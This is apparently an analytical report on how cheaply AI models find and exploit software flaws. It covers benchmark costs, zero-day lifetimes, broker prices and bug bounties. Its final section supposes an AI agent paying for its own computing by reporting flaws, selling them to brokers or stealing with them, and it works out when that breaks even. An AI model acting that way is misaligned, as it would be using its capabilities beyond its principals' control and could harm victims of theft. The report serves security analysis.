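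In an earlier version of the test, agents had internet access and sometimes succeeded by looking up the answer. Lee and colleagues caught them downloading the patch or the original crash file. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux cases in that version and 106 in the final, offline version. The grading had also changed, so internet access may not explain the whole difference.

The software that connects a model to its tools also has a large effect on cost. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave four agents the same ten tasks. Each task supplied a real program and the point where outside data enters it, so the agents didn't have to work out where an attack could begin. Any crash counted as a success, even one caused by a different flaw than the testers intended.

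| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Total fees | Fees per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 10 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

OpenCode and Cybench ran on the same model, but a solved task cost more than eleven times as much with Cybench. Lu and Chen suspect that Cybench and EnIGMA discard useful parts of their history and then have to repeat the analysis. The comparison used only ten tasks, with one run of each, so the exact ratios could easily change.

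Across the study's 200 runs, agents spent 43% of their tokens on finding and understanding the relevant code and 17% on reasoning about possible flaws. Existing methods for saving tokens often failed because they added fees of their own or made the agent less successful. Lu and Chen built a tool that records what the agent has learned about the code. In a further test of 20 tasks, it cut the cost by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode without making either agent less successful.

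Two other benchmarks measure the work that remains after a system triggers a flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's results on both in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and divides the work of exploiting them into 16 steps. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed the last step, running arbitrary code inside the engine, for 21 of the 41 flaws. The next-best model on the public scoreboard had done so for two.

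ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software. The model receives a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an exploit. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The standard version of the test switches off several defences that real systems use.

Open-weight models have since reached similar results on ExploitGym. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a system that runs several agents in parallel, and reports these results on 869 of the benchmark's flaws:

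| Model | Exploits | Average fees per case | Fees per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open-weight, with DoGNAVY-Exploit | 79 | $4.80 | $53 |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight, with DoGNAVY-Exploit | 157 | $20.91 | $116 |
| GPT-5.5 | 129 | $35.43 | $239 |

The last column includes the fees for failed cases. GLM-5.3 doubled the number of exploits, but the whole test cost about $18,200 instead of $4,200, so each additional exploit cost roughly $180. Easy flaws are cheap to exploit, and the average cost per exploit rises as a model exploits harder ones.

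On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 succeeded as often in November as Mythos Preview had in May, although the two tests may have differed in time limits and other settings. Open-weight models did poorly on SEC-bench Pro, but it tested the earlier GLM-5, which had to find each flaw itself, whereas ExploitGym supplies the flaw at the start.

### Falling costs and newer models

Xint, a company that sells automated searches for vulnerabilities, reports in *The falling cost of a hack* that it asked successive AI models to find the same critical flaw in V8, which was absent from their training data. At first, the best model available ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a model found the flaw for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

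The cost fell tenfold in two months, from $43 to $4.24, but both figures are for a single flaw that Xint chose. Xint also benefits if potential customers believe that attacks are becoming cheap. Like the $50 for the OpenBSD crash, the $4.24 leaves out the cost of failed searches. Xint tried seven models on a flaw it already knew about, while a real searcher would have to pay for every model and every file that turned up nothing.

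Newer models have exceeded several of the success rates above. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 100% on ExploitBench and found two zero-days during testing, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). Mythos Preview had scored 74.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, had scored 78%, according to an OpenAI table cited in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*. Mythos Preview had completed the final step for only 51% of the flaws, so the scores evidently give credit for partial progress. If so, 100% means that Astra completed every step for every flaw.

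OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating for models that can independently find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems (Kovacs, *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) supports that assessment. The two models that solved the institute's hardest practice network, both versions of Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 in the company's cybersecurity tests.

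A higher score doesn't always mean a lower cost, because a newer model may cost more per token or run for longer. But a model that fails less often reduces the money spent on failed attempts, which made up much of the cost in the tests above. The $2,000 figure for the Windows exploit dates from spring 2026, so it is more likely to be too high for today than too low.

Cheaper models are catching up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5, a less expensive Anthropic model, finds flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but builds far fewer exploits. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks.

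Most of these prices apply only to people the model will help. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 puzzles from hacking contests, with three attempts at each. Most models solved puzzles for $1.03 to $3.78 each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. Anthropic switched off its models' safeguards for the Windows study, and the AI Security Institute did the same for its practice network. OpenAI limits public users of Astra to reviewing and patching code.

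### Cost per confirmed finding and per proven exploit

In symbols, the formula that Pesoli and colleagues use for the cost of a confirmed finding is

(G + V) ÷ (N × s),

where G is the cost of generating candidates, V the cost of validating them, N their number and s the share confirmed. For a vulnerability with proven impact, the formula becomes

(G + V + I) ÷ (N × s × e),

where I is the cost of establishing what an attacker could do with each vulnerability, and e the share of them that an attacker could exploit.

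For OpenBSD, Anthropic has published only an upper limit for G, $20,000, and a rough value for N, so the rest of the estimate depends on assumptions. If there were 36 findings and an expert at $175 an hour spent an hour and a quarter on each, validation would cost $7,875 and the total would be $27,875. The assumed values are the midpoints of the ranges that Pesoli and colleagues use.

The result depends heavily on s, the share of findings that are genuine vulnerabilities. If all 36 are, each costs $774. Mozilla accepted about 20% of Anthropic's Firefox reports, and at that rate the OpenBSD findings would include about seven vulnerabilities, at $3,940 each. Carlini and colleagues write that all the Firefox reports were correct, which is compatible with a 20% acceptance rate because a real defect may not threaten anyone's security. A middle value of 50% gives 18 vulnerabilities at about $1,550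 each.

Proving impact adds more. If an expert needs eight hours for each of the 18 vulnerabilities, I is $25,200, and the total rises to $53,075. There are two possible guides to e:

| Assumed share that gives an attacker control | Exploitable vulnerabilities | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, as in the Windows study (8 exploits from 18 crashes) | 8 | $6,600 |
| 1 in 60, as in the test on open-source projects | 0.3 | $177,000 |

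The lower cost estimate is probably too low for OpenBSD, since the worst flaw found in the thousand runs could only crash the machine. The higher estimate is probably too high in general, because the models in the open-source test tried each entry point only once and made no dedicated effort to exploit what they found. At a rate of one in 60, a searcher would need more than three campaigns of this size to expect one flaw that gives control.

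The Windows study needs fewer assumptions. N is 21 flaws, all of which Microsoft had already confirmed were genuine, and s is 18 out of 21, the share that Mythos Preview triggered. G is $2,200, and V is close to zero because a program reran each result on a fresh machine and another AI model checked for cheating. The first formula gives $122. For the second, I is $15,700 and e is 8 out of 18, which gives $17,900 ÷ 8, or about $2,240 per exploit. Xiao and colleagues leave unclear whether the $15,700 already includes the $2,200. If it does, the figure is $1,960. Paying an expert to validate each of the 18 crashes, at the same rate as for OpenBSD, would raise the $2,240 to $2,730.

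Even on the optimistic assumption, finding an exploitable flaw in OpenBSD costs more than twice as much as a Windows exploit, and that doesn't include building the OpenBSD exploit. The Windows exploits cost less mainly because other people had already found the flaws and Microsoft had published the patches.

### How far each result is from a phone exploit

The next table places the main results on the levels that run from a candidate report to an exploit chain.

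| Test and model | Starting point | Level reached | Model fees for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview (Carlini and colleagues) | Source code | Candidate report | $417–833 |
| SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 (Lee and colleagues) | Source files and type of flaw | Proof of concept | $19 |
| Windows, Mythos Preview (Xiao and colleagues) | Patch | Proof of concept | $122 |
| ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 (*DoGNAVY-Exploit*) | Description of the flaw and a triggering input | Exploit | $116 |
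| Windows, Mythos Preview (Xiao and colleagues) | Patch | Exploit chain for a user with an account | About $2,000 |

An unconfirmed finding in OpenBSD cost more than a working exploit in ExploitGym, because searching a whole operating system for an unknown flaw is harder than exploiting one already described. An attacker building a zero-day exploit has to pay for both the search and the exploit.

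The Windows exploits in Anthropic's study are the closest to what brokers buy. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an exploit that gives an intruder more privileges on Windows, about 50 times the model fees in the study. But Crowdfense wants flaws that Microsoft doesn't know about, and Anthropic's exploits would fail on any patched machine.

A zero-click phone chain, for which Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million, is far more demanding. Unlike the Windows exploits, it has to work from outside the device. The cost of a five-link chain can't be estimated by multiplying $2,000 by five to get $10,000, because each link would have to start from an unknown flaw and fit the links before and after it. The whole chain would also need the reliability, secrecy and maintenance that buyers pay for.

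AI systems have produced some of the parts of a phone exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents to find unknown flaws in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, including one that an attacker could trigger over a network. They confirmed that the flaws were real but did not build a phone exploit from them.

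Making an exploit reliable may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. For one V8 flaw in ExploitBench, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues report that Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and that the two had dismissed it as too complex.

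### Who paid for the people and the machines

Anthropic paid security contractors to check its reports by hand before sending them to software makers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%. With the hours and wages Pesoli and colleagues assume, reviewing 198 reports would cost between $9,900 and $99,000, while the OpenBSD and FFmpeg runs together cost less than about $30,000. Software makers such as Mozilla then had to spend staff time on the reports they received.

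An attacker can avoid some of these costs because he only has to run his exploit, not persuade a software maker that the flaw matters. Checking is also easy for the flaws in most of these tests, because they involve errors in how a program uses memory, which standard tools detect automatically. A mistake in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong user approve a payment, may not cause a crash, and confirming it can require a person who understands what the program should do.

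Expert help can cost as much as the model. Bajaj and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to find and exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and won $10,000 from a Google reward programme. The agent spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's defences before a human expert found a way round it. The expert later had to correct the agent's choice of method again. At $100 to $250 an hour, an eight-hour day of such help costs $800 to $2,000, roughly the total cost of model usage for a Windows exploit. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a hardened kernel still require human expertise, but their evidence comes from a model much weaker than Mythos Preview or Astra.

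The testers also supplied the equipment. Xiao and colleagues ran Windows on virtual machines and prepared a readable reconstruction of the program's code in advance, and their $15,700 figure covers only model fees. Lee and colleagues built three versions of the software for each of their 344 flaws so they could tell whether a crash came from that flaw. Kassianik and colleagues state that their costs exclude computing infrastructure and analysts' time. These expenses can be small for open-source software, because anyone can copy the program and test it on a rented computer. Testing a phone exploit on many handset models, however, requires a collection of phones.

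The totals exclude the salaries of the researchers who designed the tests. An attacker could reuse some of their work, since Lee and colleagues have published their benchmark, but would still have to set up a system for his own targets.

### The first criminal zero-day attributed to AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI developed. It targeted a flaw in a popular open-source system administration tool, and a group of criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once.

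Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained long explanatory comments of the kind found in textbooks and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit, but did not think the model was its own Gemini. Style is indirect evidence and cannot show how much of the work the criminals did themselves. Google did not report what the exploit cost to make.

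The flaw was a logic error. The tool's developer had added an exception that let a user skip the second step of a two-step login. Automated tools that look for crashes tend to miss such errors, but an AI model can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. Most of the tests above cover only flaws that cause a crash, so they provide little evidence of what it costs to find logic errors.

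The attack may never have succeeded. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks that finding it may have prevented the exploit's use. The criminals also made errors in implementing the exploit, which probably interfered with their plans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Even a flawless version would have bypassed only the second step of the login, so the criminals still needed a valid username and password for every system.

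## How long a secret flaw lasts when AI systems are searching too

A secret flaw loses much of its value once someone else finds it independently (*rediscovery*) and reports it. Before AI systems were used to search for flaws, rediscovery was slow enough for governments to keep exploits for years. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of rediscovery since then, but defenders now find far more flaws each month, and a flaw in popular software is harder to keep secret.

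### The baseline before AI

The best measurement of how long a secret flaw lasts comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group that RAND calls BUSBY to hide its identity. An exploit "died" when somebody outside the group discovered a flaw it relied on.

| Measure | Result |
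|---|---|
| Average life after discovery | 6.9 years |
| Shortest-lived quarter | Died within 1.51 years |
| Longest-lived quarter | Survived more than 9.5 years |
| Share that others found and disclosed within a year (median) | 5.76% |
| Average life of flaws bought from outsiders | 1.4 years |
| Median time to build an exploit once the flaw was known | 22 days |

The average life is partly an extrapolation, because over half of the flaws were still publicly unknown when the data ended in March 2016. RAND used a statistical model to estimate the average and gave a range of 5.39 to 8.84 years. That range must describe uncertainty about the average rather than the spread of individual lifetimes, since a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about 18 months.

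The rediscovery rate seems too low to fit the average life, which would be about 17 years if others found a steady 5.76% of the flaws every year. But 5.76% is the median of many one-year periods that differed widely, so a few years with many rediscoveries could have shortened the average life without moving the median much. The rate also depends on the length of the period. The median was 0.87% over 90 days, and others found 40% of the flaws over the whole 14 years.

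Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted whether a flaw would last a long time. Flaws in open-source programs did not last measurably less time than flaws in closed-source programs, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference. The time it took to build an exploit also made no difference to how long it lasted.

RAND studied one skilled group's collection, and flaws in other collections may have stayed secret for more or less time. RAND could also compare the flaws only with public information. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of them and kept quiet, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered by others, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher than 5.76%. Still, Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Motherboard that the study brought data to a debate that had often relied on assertions and anecdotes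 (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

RAND treats the much shorter life of purchased flaws as a possible reason for an agency to do its own research. At least one other party already knows about a purchased flaw, and its finder may have sold it to more than one buyer. Even before AI, a broker's customer should therefore have expected a flaw to last closer to 1.4 years than to 6.9.

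Flaws can also last for decades when nobody looks in the right place. In *The day after the zero-days* (2026), Provos writes that in November 1998 he added the code containing the OpenBSD crash flaw. The flaw stayed there until an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found it in early 2026.

### A zero-day that is halfway to public

Some people in the exploit trade no longer treat all zero-days as the same product. In *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), d'Antoine, who runs the security company Margin Research, defines a *half-day* as a flaw that is still secret but lies in software that AI systems search heavily. Its holder must assume that it will not last long.

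Whether a flaw is a zero-day or a half-day depends on where it is rather than how sophisticated it is. If few AI systems examine Parcel, the invented document program, its missing length check is an ordinary zero-day. The same mistake in Firefox would be a half-day from the moment a researcher found it.

D'Antoine expects half-days to accumulate first in the most popular products. Many of the best exploit researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models in their skills using the programs they know best. These are also the programs that governments most want to break into.

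In her account, a half-day is briefly worth as much as any other zero-day, and then its value falls. Its buyer faces extra risks. The software's maker may patch the flaw, a rival may already own a copy, or the buyer may find that its own AI system has produced the same exploit. A researcher who found the flaw with another company's AI model may also have revealed it to that company.

D'Antoine does not say how many months a half-day lasts. She rejects the prediction that AI will make human researchers obsolete. Her company works in this market and has an interest in its survival, but her main warning is bad news for her own customers, who can no longer count on an exploit they buy now to work in a few years.

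### What a shorter life costs a stockpiler

Suppose an agency gains $10,000 a month from a flaw until somebody else finds it. If such flaws last 6.9 years (82.8 months) on average, the flaw's expected value is $828,000. If the average falls to six months, the expected value is $60,000, about one fourteenth as much. The six-month figure is an assumption, chosen to show the effect.

The fourteenfold loss applies only to an owner who would have used the flaw for as long as it lasted. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every month, the expected value to someone who needs the flaw for T months is

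v × L × (1 − e^(−T/L)),

where v is the monthly gain, L the average life in months, and e about 2.718. The table uses the same $10,000 a month.

| How long the owner wants to use the flaw | Value with an average life of 6.9 years | Value with an average life of six months | First value ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $9,900 | $9,200 | 1.1 |
| One year | $112,000 | $52,000 | 2.2 |
| Two years | $208,000 | $59,000 | 3.5 |
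| No limit | $828,000 | $60,000 | 13.8 |

Ablon and Bogart report that some sellers lease exploits, typically for about two years. In this example, a customer with such a lease would lose about 70% of the exploit's value, an owner with no time limit would lose 93%, and an attacker who needs the exploit for one month would lose 7%.

The difference is larger when an agency stores exploits. After a year in storage, an exploit has an 87% chance of still being secret if the average life is 6.9 years, and a 14% chance if it is six months. After two years, the chances fall to 75% and 2%. An agency that wants to keep 20 working exploits would need to replace about three a year in the first case and 40 in the second. If each exploit cost $100,000, the price Crowdfense advertises for a firewall exploit, the agency would spend $290,000 a year in the first case and $4 million in the second.

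If a secret flaw lasts six months on average, an attacker who needs the exploit only once, within a week of obtaining it, still has a 96% chance of using it before the flaw is discovered. The long life that governments paid for was never worth much to such an attacker. The time spent building the exploit matters more. At RAND's median of 22 days, the flaw has an 11% chance of being discovered before the exploit is finished, compared with 1% when flaws lasted longer. An AI system that builds the exploit in a day almost removes this risk.

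Exploit chains are affected most, because discovering any one flaw breaks the whole chain. If a chain needs five flaws and each lasts 6.9 years on average, the chain would last nearly 17 months. If each flaw lasts six months on average, the chain lasts about five weeks. A spyware company can replace each flaw that is discovered, but at that rate it would need to do so about ten times a year. For an attacker who needs to use a finished chain only once, the chain still has an 83% chance of surviving its first week.

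### How much defenders have found

Defenders shorten the life of an attacker's secret flaw only if they find the same flaw. The number of published flaws is therefore an imperfect guide, but it has grown enough to make frequent rediscovery plausible. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined data from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

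The growth in discoveries is uneven. *Signs That AI-Assisted Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping Disclosure Volumes* gives the yearly growth for large software suppliers. If searchers find flaws at random, and a secret flaw lasted an average of 6.9 years before this growth, it now lasts an average of 6.9 years divided by the factor by which discoveries have increased.

| Software | Growth in published flaws over a year | Implied average life |
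|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 563% | 1.0 year |
| VMware | 181% | 2.5 years |
| Apache | 170% | 2.6 years |
| Mozilla | 157% | 2.7 years |
| F5 | 114% | 3.2 years |

None of these estimates is as short as six months, which would require about 14 times as many discoveries as before. The estimates could be too high, because RAND's data ended a decade ago and the average life may already have fallen by 2025. They could also be too low, because some of the growth may come from minor flaws that a company would once have fixed without announcing, and the flaws in government collections are probably harder to find than average.

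Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Mythos to find and help repair flaws in important software. The Next Web reports that Mythos found 10,000 flaws in a month and that patching could not keep up. In May 2026 Anthropic opened a public record of its disclosures and said Claude had produced 23,019 findings. VulnCheck later checked the record, which The Next Web says has stopped growing.

After a model finds a flaw, developers still have to accept the report and repair the flaw. Mozilla accepted about 20% of the reports that Anthropic sent it in early 2026, and at that rate the 23,019 findings would include about 4,600 accepted vulnerabilities. The share could be much higher for Mythos, a stronger model than the one Anthropic used then. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many of these flaws were already in secret stockpiles, which is what we would need to know to measure how fast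 those stockpiles are shrinking.

Some evidence suggests that AI finds the kinds of flaw that stockpilers value. Markovic reports that half of the flaws Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the suspected AI finds low-risk, compared with 69% of the rest. It attributes much of the difference to the people running the searches, who point AI agents at sensitive parts of important systems. These searches still threaten stockpiles, because a spy would search the same parts.

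By July 2026, attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws found by AI, according to VulnCheck figures reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). The Next Web puts the share at 1.4% for all published flaws, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

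Google's figures are less comforting. Only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026 had been used in attacks that Google observed, but the number of exploited flaws still rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or from about 11 a month to 18. The number of zero-days that attackers used rose from eight a month to 11. If defenders were fixing flaws faster than attackers could find new ones, zero-day attacks should eventually become rarer, but they had not by August.

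The rise doesn't prove the supply is growing. The owner of a half-day has good reason to use it before someone else finds it, so faster rediscovery could temporarily increase zero-day attacks as owners use up their stocks. Attackers may also be finding more flaws with AI. Google's published totals can't separate these explanations.

Flaws that were already public, known as n-days, account for about four of the seven additional exploited flaws a month, based on rounded monthly averages. Greig's news article *Google* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the growth reflected attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into weapons "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

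A defender's discovery can help attackers. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and the flaw became public in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days and five more within a week. Anyone who had secretly known about the flaw no longer had it to themselves, and the six groups now had a way into organisations that had not yet installed the patch.

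Many flaws advertised on criminal forums also stay secret. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77% of the flaws in BI.ZONE's study of forum advertisements never received a public description. If sellers posted the advertisements evenly over the study's ten months and every flaw was genuine, the 23% that did receive one would suggest that a flaw stays secret for about a year and a half on average after it is advertised. This figure is very rough, because invented flaws never receive a description, which makes the average look longer, and a vague advertisement may be impossible to match with a flaw that has since become public.

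### Why the supply does not run out

The number of undiscovered flaws depends on how quickly programmers add them and how quickly searchers find them. If programmers add n flaws a year and searchers find a share r of the existing ones each year, the number remaining settles at n ÷ r. With 1,000 new flaws a year and a 10% discovery rate, 10,000 remain. If AI raises the discovery rate to 50%, the number falls to 2,000. If developers then write code three times as fast with just as many mistakes per line, it rises to 6,000.

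New code contains many mistakes. Ablon and Bogart cite an estimate of three to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines, and a tenth to a hundredth as many after thorough review. At those rates, a million new lines would contain 3,000 to 20,000 bugs before review and 30 to 2,000 after. Only a fraction would be useful to an attacker, but a large program can gain a million lines in a few years.

AI software is a growing source of flaws. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related programs between January 2025 and August 2026, and more than 1,500 of them became public in 2026. Half of those 2026 flaws were in programs that coordinate AI agents. These programs are too new to have had years of review, and companies often connect them to valuable data. *Cybersecurity Monday* (2026), by Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, lists several other serious new flaws from November alone, so a year of intensive searching has not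 found every flaw in older kinds of software.

Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it. D'Antoine describes decades of accumulated defects and sees no clear way for automated patching to keep pace with automated discovery. Software makers struggle to tell which reported flaws an attacker could really use, so they may spend weeks on harmless defects while a dangerous one remains unfixed.

These delays reduce a stockpiler's loss. Suppose a defender finds a flaw after six months, the maker takes 90 days to write a patch, and the target takes another 43 days to install it, the median Verizon found for flaws already under attack. The exploit then works for more than ten months instead of six. The same delays extend an average life of 6.9 years to about 7.3, so finding the flaw after six months cuts the exploit's working time roughly eightfold instead of fourteenfold. An intelligence agency may still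 stop using the exploit as soon as the maker learns of the flaw, because investigators can then look for signs of its use, but a criminal who doesn't mind being noticed can continue until the target installs the patch.

Some flaws never get a patch. Ablon and Bogart classified 13 of BUSBY's flaws as "immortal" because the maker no longer maintained the software. AI searches can reveal such a flaw, but they can't remove it from the machines that still run the program. D'Antoine points out that an exploit for a publicly known flaw remains useful when the maker doesn't patch the target's version. Old routers and industrial equipment are therefore likely to keep their flaws much longer than browsers do.

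The supply therefore changes in composition as well as size. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* expects AI systems to clear away the obvious flaws first. In an invented collection of 100 secret flaws, suppose 80 are easy for AI models to find and stay secret for six months on average, while the other 20 are hard to find and stay secret for 6.9 years on average. After a year about 28 are still secret, including 17 of the hard ones. After two years about 16 are still secret, including about 15 of the hard ones.

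That result assumes that a flaw that is hard to find will stay hard to find. Xint's repeated test on a single Chrome flaw suggests otherwise, since successive models went from missing it to finding it for a few dollars within months. Next year's models may easily find a flaw that this year's miss, so an owner can't safely estimate how much longer a flaw will stay secret from how long it already has.

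### Whether AI makes exploits cheaper or dearer

Some writers expect AI to produce a glut of newly discovered flaws. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted in his early 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that coding agents would change the economics of exploit development within months, and that people would do much of the important research simply by pointing an agent at a program's source code and asking for zero-days. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes a "supply shock" to bug bounties. If discovering a critical flaw costs tens of dollars in model fees instead of thousands in labour, a software maker has little reason to keep paying the old rewards.

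In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that the hardest discoveries are not becoming a commodity. He writes for AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding flaws. He reasons that a growing supply should have pushed prices down, but by his account the top price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now $7 million to $9 million.

Vlcek begins by explaining that when everyone asks the same few public models to search the same program, they tend to find the same flaws. An attacker who finds one this way can expect defenders to find it almost immediately, so it has little resale value. A flaw that only one searcher can find keeps its value and may become more valuable as the easier ones disappear. Vlcek says that when AISLE ran different analysis tools on identical code, their lists of flaws overlapped very little. If so, a searcher with an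 unusual method could still find flaws that last.

His price series does not measure AI's effect on the market, because the $7 million and $9 million figures match Crowdfense's 2024 price list, which predates the models that can build complex exploits. Prices rose before 2024 for other reasons, including stronger phone defences and a change in the products brokers bought. AISLE also profits from the belief that ordinary AI models can't find the most important flaws. The argument about exclusivity may well be right, but it rests on AISLE's own comparisons and general reasoning, not on recent sales.

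The two predictions partly concern different products. The Internet Governance Project discusses rewards for researchers who report single flaws for repair, and it expects the market to split instead of disappearing. Vlcek accepts that easy flaws, and exploits for published ones, have lost most of their value. Easy flaws can be plentiful while zero-click phone chains are scarce. The two sources disagree mainly about how quickly AI systems will master the work that still sells for millions.

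D'Antoine expects prices to become unstable. She thinks the market for half-days could swing quickly between shortage and oversupply, depending on the product, the type of exploit and the abilities of the latest open models. She also reports that Apple had paused its bug bounty programme by August 2026, and connects the pause with the difficulty of telling important flaws from harmless ones. The pause suggests a glut of reports, but it is weak evidence about the supply of exploits that a spyware company would buy.

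No public record appears to give the price paid for an exploit in late 2026, and Crowdfense's offers predate the strongest current models. The figures from criminal forums are asking prices. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) records a seller who wanted $80,000 in May for a zero-day in Joomla, a widely used program for running websites, but it doesn't show that anyone paid. One advertisement also can't show a trend without an earlier price for the same product.

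Even a new price list would be hard to interpret unless buyers also knew how long the exploits lasted. If AI-assisted defenders cut the life of an exploit chain from a year to three months and the broker halves its price, the buyer pays twice as much for each month of use.

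## Whether an agent could earn money from the flaws it finds

Some attackers have to buy software flaws, but an AI agent that finds them could try to pay for its own computing by reporting them for a reward, selling them to a broker, or using them to steal. People have already collected rewards for flaws that AI agents found. When Anthropic tested theft from newly published programs, entirely in simulation, the profit averaged $109 per exploit.

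### The break-even condition

A search pays for itself on average when

p × B > c,

where p is the chance that one run leads to a payment, B the size of the payment, and c the cost of the run.

The SEC-bench Pro benchmark provides a real value for B. While building and running it, Lee and colleagues found three real flaws outside the test set. Two were zero-days in Chrome's V8 engine, and the third, in Firefox's engine, was already on record. Google paid $20,000 for one of the V8 flaws. That amount was not exceptional, since the 103 V8 flaws in the benchmark had earned their finders more than $1.5 million from Google, or over $14,500 each on average.

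Suppose a run costs $20, the average for Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD. With a $20,000 reward, the agent breaks even if one run in 1,000 leads to a payment. If it must also pay a human expert to check its findings, at the rates assumed earlier for OpenBSD, 1,000 runs cost about $27,900, so about one run in 720 must lead to a payment.

Duplicates reduce the chance of payment because programs such as Apple's reward only the first complete report of a flaw. If q is the chance that a run finds a qualifying flaw and d is the chance that somebody else has already reported it, the chance of payment is p = q × (1 − d). An agent that finds a qualifying flaw in one run out of 500 only just breaks even at $20 a run if others have already reported half of those flaws. As more AI systems search the same popular programs, d rises, so rediscovery cuts bounty hunters' income as well as hurting stockpilers.

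An agent without savings could also go broke before its first payment, even if its runs are profitable on average. Suppose each run costs $20 and one in 500 leads to a $20,000 payment, so that a run brings in $40 on average. An agent that starts with $2,000 can afford 100 runs and has an 82% chance of using up its money before it earns anything. With $20,000, the chance falls to 14%. The agent also has to wait to be paid. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days and usually decides on the reward only after fixing the flaw.

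### Bug bounties after the flood of AI reports

Google paid researchers more than $17 million in 2025, a record, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives the number of recipients as 747, which makes the average about $23,000. Chrome accounted for $3.7 million and Google Cloud for $3.57 million. An agent that won 1% of the total would have earned about $170,000.

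The largest rewards are now close to what brokers offer. Apple's top award is $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Crowdfense, a broker, advertises prices starting at $5 million for a zero-click iPhone chain. Apple pays its full reward for such an attack only if the researcher submits the whole working chain, which is much harder than finding one flaw.

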